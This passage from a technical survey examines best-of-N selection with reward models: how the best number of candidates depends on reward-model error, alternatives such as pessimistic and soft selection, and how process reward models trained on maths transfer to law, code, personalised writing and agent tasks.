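The damage is greatest when errors are rare and fairly large. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a reward model could overrate one answer in a hundred by 0.1 and score all the others perfectly. A test on typical answers would barely show the fault, but a set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer.

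Setting $R_{\max}=1$ and dropping the constants and logarithms leaves $C/N+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. For $C=10$ this gives:

| N | Regret estimate, ε = 0.01 | Regret estimate, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| 34 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 159 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 3.17 |

The best N is $(2C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, about 159 for the smaller error and 34 for the larger one. An engineer who tuned N on familiar tasks could therefore draw more than four times the best number of candidates on new tasks where the reward model's error is ten times larger.

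These numbers show the shape of the trade-off and are not forecasts. The theorem applies only when N is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. Even if the constant is 1, this minimum is 46 for the smaller error, so N = 10 is outside the theorem's range. Values above 1 are uninformative, since regret can't exceed the reward scale.

Huang and colleagues construct problems in which regret grows like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. This shows that quality can fall as $N$ grows, which a rising upper bound on regret alone would not prove. These problems are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do much better.

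### The pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues also argue that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable regret even at its best N. Its guaranteed regret is then about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, while no method can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, those are 0.10 and 0.03. The gap arises because raising N finds better answers but also makes best-of-N more likely to select an answer that the reward model overrates.

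Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs by adding a caution parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the fitted curve):

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ over the candidates equals 1.
3. Give each candidate its own value of that expression as a weight, so that candidates below the cut-off get zero.
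4. Go through a set of candidates, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the generator.

Suppose four equally common answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With $\beta=0.2$, the cut-off is 0.4, and the target probabilities are 75% for the top answer and 25% for the next one. With $\beta=0.05$, the target probability of the top answer is 100%. With $\beta=1$, all four answers have a positive target probability, from 16% for the lowest-scoring to 36% for the highest.

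However large N becomes, this rule makes an answer at most about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the generator, so a rare answer with a mistakenly high score stays fairly rare. With the right $\beta$, the rule's guarantee matches the best any method can guarantee, and it does not get worse as N grows. Actual performance can still decline with N if it starts out better than the guarantee.

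The experiments used 20,000 answers per question from each generator. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 candidates.

| Test and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU maths and chemistry, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
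| MMLU maths and chemistry, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

OASST, the smallest reward model, made best-of-N worse than a single answer on two of the three tests. With the other three reward models, best-of-N still beat a single answer at 8,192 candidates, although it may have done better with fewer. Many of the differences between the methods are within the reported uncertainty, which is about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other two tests.

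The comparison also favours the pessimistic method because it uses that method's best $\beta$ but fixes N at a very large value for best-of-N. The result is good evidence that pessimism protects against a badly chosen N, but it does not show that pessimism beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### The reply from win rate

In 2026, Sriraman and Block defended the simpler method, best-of-N, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic method in practice, or did as well with fewer samples. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to what the earlier theory measured.

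Their measure of success is the *win rate*, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is roughly how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two generated responses is better. Adding up the ways in which selection can go wrong, they bound the regret in win rate by a constant times

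$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})+\mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\|\pi),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

The term $\mathcal E_M$ is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the generator's. If the generator is right one time in ten, $\mathcal E_M$ is $1-M/10$ until M reaches 10, and zero after that. Like the earlier bound, this one has a term that decreases as N grows and a term that increases.

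The lower bound differs. Sriraman and Block prove that, by this measure, no selector can guarantee regret more than a logarithmic factor below that of best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

| | Expected-reward analysis | Win-rate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true reward | Chance of beating a generator response |
| Reward-model error | Squared error of the scores | Disagreement about pairs |
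| Coverage | Average probability ratio | Probability above M times the generator's |
| Best-of-N at its best N | Can fall short of the limit | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N at very large N | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Whether drawing more candidates appears to hurt depends mostly on how success is measured. Suppose 1% of responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.2. A selector that always returns one of the top 1% has an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 99.5%. One that misses them but always finds the best of the rest has an average reward of 0.2 and a win rate of 99%. The examples that make best-of-N look bad in the earlier analysis rely on rare, very valuable responses like the top 1% here, which hardly affect the win rate.

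Squared error and pairwise error can also differ. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change best-of-N's choices or the pairwise error, but it can make the squared error very large. Conversely, when many responses are nearly equal, tiny errors can change their order, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays small.

Win rate is a natural measure for chat, where the training data are usually human choices between pairs of responses. But it ignores the size of a win or loss, so a disastrous response counts the same as one that is slightly worse than the alternative. Average reward is the better measure when rare failures are very harmful, or when an excellent answer is worth far more than a good one.

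The disagreement largely disappears for right-or-wrong tasks. If the selector's accuracy is $a$ and the generator's is $p$, the win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-p)$, so it rises with the selector's accuracy. Huang and colleagues' bound also improves in this case because its first term shrinks exponentially with N, and tuned best-of-N is then nearly optimal. In the simplified example, replacing $C/N$ with $e^{-N/C}$ moves the best N to about 50 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 22 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the best N is still smaller when the reward model is less accurate.

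Sriraman and Block agree that a very large N can hurt. As a remedy, they propose drawing N candidates, keeping the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$, and returning one of those at random. With M = 16, the method returns the top candidate of 16, a random one of the top 10 out of 160, or a random one of the top 100 out of 1,600. For a fixed M, drawing more candidates makes the cut-off more precise without making selection more extreme.

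The guarantee for this variant does not worsen with N, but someone still has to choose M, and too large an M lets through the same errors as too large an N. The paper contains no experiments, and it predicts that ordinary best-of-N will remain the usual choice when people don't need protection against a large N.

### The top of the ROC curve

For right-or-wrong tasks, the turning point can be described more exactly. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy on a single question depends only on the generator's success rate $p$ and the reward model's ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted, $T$, against the share of wrong answers accepted, $F$, as the acceptance threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest.

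As N grows, best-of-N depends increasingly on the start of this curve, where only the highest scores pass. Rakhsha and colleagues found that accuracy tends to $cp/(1-p+cp)$, where $p$ is the generator's accuracy and $c$ is the curve's slope at the origin. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 81%, a slope of 1 gives 30%, and a slope of 0.2 gives 8%. If some right answers score above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%.

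Accuracy can fall as N grows only if the curve is non-concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere. This happens when higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right over some range of scores. The invented Model A from the discussion of pairwise accuracy is an extreme case. Its highest scores all go to wrong answers, so its curve starts flat.

Results at small N aren't enough to tell whether drawing more candidates will eventually lower accuracy. With two candidates, accuracy depends on the area under the whole ROC curve, as the two-candidate formula implies, and the part near the origin contributes very little. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a reward model's accuracy has a limit below 100% as N grows, other reward models can have arbitrarily close accuracy up to any chosen N and then approach 0% or 100%. Even if the curve is concave, which rules out a fall, results at small N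 aren't enough to tell whether accuracy will level off below 100% or keep rising to 100%.

The theory was tested by scoring 1,000 answers to each of a few questions. On one GSM8K question, several language models used as scorers gave almost the same accuracy with up to three candidates, but different accuracy with more. Across the whole GSM8K test, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few candidates, and the larger one did better only with more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this work by combining the ROC curve with the generator's coverage to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

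### Averages and spreads

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how a sensible reward model can end up ranking wrong answers highest. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the group of answers (right or wrong) with the higher average score usually wins, but with many, the group with the wider spread of scores usually does, because its highest scores are further above its average.

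Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. Four patterns are possible:

| | Right answers vary more | Wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers average higher | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers average higher | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

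In the rise-then-fall case, the two groups' top scores meet at roughly

$$N^\star=e^{g^2/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

This turning point is extremely sensitive to how the scores are distributed. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, $N^\star$ is about 270,000, which is too many to draw in practice. If it is 1.4, $N^\star$ is 23, and halving the gap between the averages then lowers $N^\star$ to 2. Two studies could easily disagree about whether more candidates hurt because the spread of scores differs slightly between their reward models.

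Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, using six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores. Under these conditions, accuracy can rise and then fall as more candidates are drawn. Some measured accuracy curves fell, while others levelled off or kept rising slowly.

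One proposed stopping rule needs no answer key. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule raised accuracy and saved computation in cases where best-of-N declined. It didn't raise accuracy where more candidates kept helping. The rule's weak point is how it labels the two curves, because the labels would be reversed if the reward model scored a common wrong answer higher than the right one.

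The risk of selecting a wrong answer is highest on hard questions, even with a simple pass-or-fail check. Suppose a check wrongly passes 0.5% of wrong answers. If one candidate in ten passes, about 5% of the passes are false. If only one in a hundred passes, about half of the passes are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same tendency when human experts rechecked answers that had passed. The more samples it took to get a pass, the more often the pass was false. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

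### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N replaces the top-score rule with a weighted lottery. Candidate $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice stricter. At $\beta=0$, every candidate has the same chance, and as $\beta$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and $\beta=8$, the chances are 67%, 30% and 3%.

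Aminian and colleagues tested the softer rule on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, using a 1-billion-parameter generator and up to 256 candidates. A language model scored each selected reply for harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and the softer rule reduced the decline. The practical difference was small, because the plotted scores spanned only about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. With a strong reward model, they spanned about 0.35. Softening the choice can limit the decline caused by a weak reward model, but it can't produce the gain that a stronger one would.

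Their theory also shows that if no score is wrong by more than $e$, the selected answer is at most $2e$ worse than the best candidate, whatever N is. The $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ term in the earlier bound grows with N without limit because that bound assumes only a small average error, so a few answers can still have very large errors.

The softer methods all work by limiting how much selection can raise the probability of any one answer, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1:

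| Method | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N times |
| Pessimistic selection | About $1/\beta$ times |
| Random choice from the top $1/M$ | M times |
| Soft best-of-N | $e^\beta$ times |

N itself also acts as a limit in ordinary best-of-N. A well-chosen N already provides much of the protection that the other methods offer, and each of those methods has its own setting to tune.

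### Measuring the right N

The most direct way to choose N is to measure accuracy on labelled questions from the task, with the generator and reward model that will be used. The pool method described earlier gives the curve of accuracy against N from one set of candidates. The curve must extend to the largest N under consideration, since a curve that is still rising at N = 16 doesn't show what happens at N = 256.

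Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that shows what to look for. Sort the scores into bands. For each band $b$, let $q_b$ be the share of its candidates that are right, and $R_b$ the share of all candidates that score in that band or lower. Then accuracy with N candidates is

$$\sum_b\big(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\big)\,q_b$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the top score falls in band $b$. Suppose that on one question, 70% of candidates get low scores and 20% of those are correct, 28% get middling scores and 60% of those are correct, and 2% get high scores and 40% of those are correct.

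| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32% | 49% | 54% | 45% | 40% |

Whether a large N helps depends on the highest-scoring 2% of candidates, even though they barely affect accuracy at N = 1. A test with only a few candidates per question would show the reward model to be useful without revealing the decline in accuracy at larger N.

This also makes labelling by hand more manageable. With a pool of 1,024 candidates and N = 256, the 16 highest-scoring candidates contain the winner about 99% of the time, so people can label only those 16. Smaller values of N require either labels further down the ranking or a smaller pool.

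The bands should be measured question by question where possible. On a set of software-repair tasks, Iyengar found that pooling scores across tasks made the scorer look better than it was at separating good and bad attempts at the same task, because easier tasks got higher scores overall. Even with a correction for this, the formula's forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when extended from a pilot of two to six attempts to as many as 16, compared with 1.6 points for a simple power-law curve. But a power law fitted to rising accuracy keeps rising, so it can't predict a fall. Measuring at the N in question avoids relying on either forecast.

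Comparing two values of N takes a paired test and enough questions, as comparing two selectors does. When the difference is too small to detect, the smaller N is better because it uses less computation.

The best N also has to be measured again when the task changes. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect checkers, on candidates from the same Llama model. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 candidates. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, while using a single language-model judge to accept candidates gave 46% to 49%.

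## Whether a reward model carries over to new tasks

*Task shift* is the use of a reward model on subjects or task types unlike its training data. To measure its effect, we have to separate a decline in the reward model's ability to pick correct answers from a change in question difficulty. Weaver's accuracy was about 43% on GPQA and at least 86% on MATH-500, but GPQA is harder, so the generator produces fewer correct candidates and even a good selector would do worse. The gap therefore doesn't prove that Weaver's scores were less useful on GPQA.

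A fair test uses the same generator and the same N on the familiar task and the new one, and draws fresh candidates for the new one. It compares the reward model's gain over majority voting on the two tasks. Beating a randomly chosen candidate is too easy a test. In Fanconi and colleagues' transfer experiment, the reward models always did so, but they beat majority voting in only one of twelve cases.

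The test should also include oracle accuracy, to show whether better selection could have improved the results. Lucky guesses inflate oracle accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the accuracy achieved with a reward model trained on the new task is a more realistic upper limit.

### From maths to law and history

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran most of this test in *VersaPRM*. They took 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, removed 41 duplicates, and generated candidate answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used several PRMs trained on maths to weight the votes of 16 candidates, using the minimum rule. The table shows the gain over plain voting, in percentage points, for one of these PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and for two that the group trained, LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM. LlamaPRM800K was trained only on PRM800K's human labels for maths, and VersaPRM is the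 same model after further training on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Voting accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Health | 63.4% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Law | 35.9% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
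| Philosophy | 44.8% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| All except maths | 56.6% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added 4.8 points in maths and 0.7 across all the other subjects. Its 0.2-point gain in history amounts to less than one question. The gains in physics and chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, were between those in maths and history. This fits Lightman and colleagues' exam results, where a maths-trained PRM also beat voting in physics and chemistry. All five maths-trained PRMs that Zeng and colleagues tested gained more in maths than in the other subjects combined.

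Weighted voting makes these failures look mild, because it gives roughly the same result as plain voting when a reward model's scores carry no information. Best-of-N selects by score alone, so uninformative scores don't return it to the voting result. With best-of-N, the open maths PRMs did not beat plain voting in any group of subjects outside maths, while VersaPRM beat it in every group.

VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K with extra training on the MMLU-Pro solutions that Lee and colleagues later adapted. The training data covered up to 500 questions per subject, none from the test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a larger Llama model marked the first bad step. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

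Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions marked fully correct and 70% on those marked flawed. From this they estimate that about 75% of all the solutions have correct labels, though with only 90 checks the estimate could be off by nine points in either direction. When the labelling model wasn't given the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, its agreement with the hand-checked "fully correct" labels fell from 83% to 7%.

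The paper's abstract contrasts VersaPRM's 7.9-point gain in law with a 1.3-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In the detailed results, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gains only 0.35 points, and the PRM that gains 1.3 is Math-Shepherd's. LlamaPRM800K is a better comparison than either because it differs from VersaPRM only in lacking the extra training, which raised the gain in law from 1.0 to 7.9 points.

With 150 questions per subject, Wang's $p(1-p)$ rule gives a standard error of about four points for the gain in one subject. The true figure is probably lower, because weighted and plain voting use the same candidates and often return the same answer. If VersaPRM changed the outcome on 12% of the law questions, for example, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The gain in law would then be two to three standard errors, but it is also the largest of 14, so some of it is probably luck. VersaPRM's gain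 in history is about two questions, and the gap between law and history could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain in maths is only about seven questions, and it is believable mainly because the same family of PRMs also beat voting on larger maths tests.

The pooled results are more reliable. Across roughly 1,900 questions outside maths, VersaPRM's gain over voting is about three standard errors by the same rule, while LlamaPRM800K's is only about one. So the data support the claim that training on many subjects helps outside maths, but not a ranking of the subjects.

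VersaPRM's training included law questions from the same benchmark, so law isn't a new task for it. Its success there shows that suitable training can remove a task shift, not that a reward model can cope with one. The success could also have come from familiarity with the format of MMLU-Pro questions. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the maths part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The PRM trained on the mixture did better in maths and in the other subjects, so familiarity with the format isn't the whole explanation.

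### From maths to code

Chen and colleagues found much better transfer from maths to programming. They trained one PRM on maths solutions and another on programming solutions, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used each to choose among eight candidates on four programming tests. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tests, calculated from their results.

| Generator | No selection | Majority voting | Maths PRM | Code PRM |
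|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The maths PRM won eight of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied two. The differences are small. The PRM's largest lead on HumanEval+ is about six of the 164 problems, and the study reports no error bars.

A tie between the two PRMs could mean that skill in checking maths carries over to code, or that the code PRM is weak. A language model labelled the code data, while the maths data included human labels. The comparison with voting is also less clear than in maths, because voting on programs requires a rule for deciding which ones match. The maths PRM's lead over voting shrank from more than four points with the weakest generator to about one with the strongest.

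Maths and code seem similar, since in both a solution builds up step by step and one wrong step usually ruins the result. Toshniwal and colleagues' maths-trained selector, which compared candidates side by side, kept about four-fifths of its benefit on a programming test. But maths PRMs added only 0.3 to 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro's computer science questions, which are exam questions that don't involve writing a program. Transfer may therefore depend more on the form of the task than on its subject.

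*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) offers more evidence that a reward model carries over better to tasks similar to those in its training data. Its step labels come from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The experiment held out one task at a time, trained a PRM on the rest, and used it to guide three generators on the held-out task. Results improved in all 12 combinations, by 1.98 points on average. The gain was 2.53 points on each of the two maths tests and 1.97 on HumanEval, which implies only about 0.9 on MMLU, a broad exam. The training data still contained other maths problems when GSM8K was held out and other programming problems when HumanEval was held out, but it contained nothing closely similar to MMLU.

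The tests by Zeng and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also differ in more than subject. Chen and colleagues' PRMs have about nine times as many parameters as VersaPRM and were trained from a general model that could already write programs. Testing maths PRMs with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters on both code and MMLU-Pro would show how much of the contrast comes from size.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a shared pattern in the responses their PRMs select. They measured how strongly each response activates each weight of a language model, and compared these patterns between maths and code responses. The similarity score was 30.95 for responses the PRMs selected and 26.75 for unselected ones. In one example, a response that reconsidered its own work received high scores. The similarity measure can't show whether the PRMs have a general ability to recognise good reasoning or merely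 a tendency to score responses highly when they visibly double-check themselves.

### Training on coherence

*ContextPRM* aims to make transfer easier by changing the PRM's input. An ordinary PRM scores each step given the question and every earlier step. ContextPRM is given only the question, the previous step and the current one, and scores whether the current step follows. A ten-step solution becomes ten separate training examples.

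The labels changed too, because GPT-4o mini relabelled VersaPRM's 84,098 training solutions. It marked a step as bad if the step misread the problem, contradicted the reasoning, took an irrelevant direction or contained an error. It found a bad step in 25% of the solutions that had none under the old labels. In 57% of the rest, it placed the first bad step earlier than the old labels had.

On the nine subjects furthest from maths, weighted voting with ContextPRM beat plain voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for PRMs trained on maths. These subjects have about 1,300 test questions, so the 4.3-point lead over VersaPRM is roughly three standard errors by Wang's rule. Zeng and colleagues reported a larger gain for VersaPRM on these subjects, 3.3 points with 16 candidates, which would make the lead smaller. In maths, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points below VersaPRM.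 The paper describes this as a trade-off for generalising, but the difference is only about three questions.

In these subjects, the new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by 0.8 points, and the new input format alone by 1.1. Together they improved on it by 4.3 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The paper's explanation is that a model judging transitions needs labels made for that purpose. This is plausible, though repeated training runs would make it more convincing.

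A further experiment tested task shift directly by training ContextPRM on one subject at a time and testing it on all of them. The average gain over voting was 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy, 1.7 on physics and 1.2 on history. The paper concludes that subjects rich in argument teach more transferable skills than subjects rich in facts. History's small gain may also be due to a lack of data, because the training set contains only 81 history questions. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences, since philosophy has just 199 questions.

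It's also unclear how much of ContextPRM's success comes from coherence, because its labels count steps with factual errors as bad. In one of the paper's examples, a step is coherent but wrongly states that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. ContextPRM gave that step a score of 0.01, and VersaPRM gave it 0.98.

One failure reported in the paper involves a legal question about a sports fan who gets into a fight with a group of three friends. One of the three punches the fan, and an unidentified member of the group hits the fan on the head with a bottle. The fan seeks damages for the head injury from the man who threw the punch. In the candidate solution, the claim fails because the fan can't prove who used the bottle. The correct answer is that the man is liable anyway because the three were acting together. Both PRMs scored the mistaken step at about 0.98.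 The reasoning is internally consistent, and spotting the mistake requires knowing the law.

### When the standard of quality changes

Exam questions in law and maths can both be judged by whether the answer is right, but the best response to a writing task depends on what the reader wants.

*RMGAP* tests whether reward models can follow such preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four requests, each best met by a different response. For the task of defining armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition, and another is for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

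Since the same four responses serve all four requests, a reward model that ignored the stated preference would pick the right response exactly 25% of the time. The best of 24 model configurations, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to rank all four responses, scored 49.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller trained reward model, scored 49.2%. A selector that followed the stated preference in a third of cases and ignored it in the rest would score about the same.

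Rewording the request often changed the ranking. The Skywork model put the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a request 58% of the time, and the large Qwen3 model did so 16% of the time. Language models wrote the requests and the responses, so requests from real users might reveal different weaknesses in the reward models.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested selection for individual style. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated up to 64 candidates for a new text, given examples or a summary of a user's past writing. The quality measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a candidate shares, in order, with a reference text for that user. The oracle picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L. Four general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also selected candidates, and the table shows the headroom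 recovered by the best of them at N = 64.

| Type of writing | Dataset | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | News headlines | 4% |
| | Titles of research papers | 2% |
| | Tweets | 8% |
| Long answers | Arts | −5% |
| | Lifestyle | −5% |
| | Society | 0% |
| Explaining a recommendation | Amazon | 23% |
| | Yelp | 6% |
| | Google | 11% |

The paper's maximum of 23% comes from Amazon alone, and no other dataset reached 12%. These figures favor the reward models because they use the best of the four on each dataset. On the short texts, the individual models' scores mostly stayed flat or declined as N rose from 1 to 64. On a scale from 0 to 1, InternLM2's reward model lost 0.038 on paper titles and 0.025 on tweets, while the only model to improve gained at most 0.009. The long-answer datasets have 77 to 108 test prompts each, so the small negative values there could be noise.

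The oracle also overstates the possible gain. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, picked the same best candidate as ROUGE-L in only 12% to 37% of cases, so part of the headroom comes from candidates that happen to score well on one measure. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the four reward models on each dataset, it still recovered 22% to 70% of the headroom. A much smaller scorer, with 2.8 million parameters, also beat all four general models on every dataset. It takes the generator's internal representation of each candidate as input and is trained on the generator's own candidates.

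When Ma and colleagues gave their trained scorers another user's information on the three recommendation datasets, the average ROUGE-L of the selected texts changed by at most 0.0008. This suggests that the general models' failure was not due to a poor grasp of each user's taste. The generator had already used the personal information when writing the candidates, and the trained scorers had mainly learned which candidates resemble the kind of text in each dataset. General reward models instead favour broad qualities that people tend to like in a chatbot's reply.

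The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about transfer. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist reward models in three areas and combines them into one generative model. On creative writing, which was outside those areas, the combined model scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained on all three areas at once when picking the best response from a list, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pairs of responses.

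### Agents and professional work

An agent's attempt at a task can involve hundreds of actions, and a reward model has to judge the record of those actions or their result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses no task-specific training. It prompts a general language model to compare attempts in pairs, and uses the same method for software, robotics and medical-record tasks. With three attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, single attempts succeeded 76.1% of the time, selected attempts 78.2%, and the oracle 84.4%. The method recovered about a quarter of the headroom. The gain is about ten problems, or roughly one standard error by Wang's rule, so this result alone is weak evidence.

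Other groups train reward models for one kind of agent. *SWE-RM* (2025) is built for software repair and accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, far longer than any maths solution in the studies above. A reward model trained on short solutions may fail on such tasks simply because its training data included no inputs that long.

Transfer between related agent tasks seems possible but can require additional training. *Best-of-Q* (2026) ranks the possible next actions of an agent that uses websites. A ranker trained on other sites still helped on Google Flights, but it needed more training data to match one trained on Google Flights. The training and test tasks differed only modestly, because a language model had invented the training tasks using Google Flights tasks as examples. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) studied agents that carry out instructions in simulated physical surroundings. On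 tasks unlike their training, extra computation helped reliably only after fine-tuning the verifier, partly on artificial examples of failure.

*DC-W2S* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on three types of human cell beat majority voting on a fourth. On a separate biology task outside the training data, a version trained on 100,000 filtered examples did better than one trained on the full set. Noisy labels may therefore harm transfer even when they make the training set larger.

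The evidence in medicine and law is mostly about tasks similar to those in the reward model's training. Lee and colleagues' generative ORM kept its lead on medical and law exams, but its training had included health and law questions. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) covers a bigger shift, from medicine to finance and law. After training with an improved medical reward, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 7.4 points on finance tasks and 5.6 on legal ones. These gains show that the generator's new skills transferred, but not that the reward could pick the best of several legal answers, because the reward was used there to train the generator.

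RMGAP and MMLU-Pro are both in English, so the results on them don't show whether a reward model trained on English answers can select answers in another language.

### Why reward models fail on new tasks

A reward model may fail on a new subject because it lacks knowledge of that subject. The sports fan case fits this explanation. Zeng and colleagues also found that their multi-subject training worked less well when they started from a Qwen model specialised in maths, which they attribute to that model's weaker general knowledge. But missing knowledge can't explain everything. VersaPRM and LlamaPRM800K come from the same general-purpose Llama model, and VersaPRM's extra training contained at most 500 law questions, too few to teach much law. The Llama model probably already contained a good deal of legal knowledge, but training on maths alone hadn't taught it to use that knowledge when judging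 steps.

Another possibility is that the reward model learned surface cues, such as how a good maths solution usually looks. ArmoRM's sharp drop from RewardBench's maths pairs to RewardMATH showed that reward models can depend on style. RMGAP's unstable rankings show that they can also be sensitive to how a request is worded. However, there is only indirect evidence that surface cues explain the drop from maths to subjects such as law. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of maths-only and mixed training data rules out only one cue, the question format.

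New tasks may also involve different kinds of mistakes. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had language models check their own work, and compared checking the reasoning with checking only the outcome. Checking the reasoning worked better on reasoning tasks but did very badly on instruction following. For example, a model's reasoning may state that the answer will have exactly three bullet points, but the answer may have a different number. A checker that concentrates on the reasoning misses this mistake because the reasoning contains no error. Similarly, a step-by-step check misses the omitted actions that Fan, Cong and colleagues described in agents.

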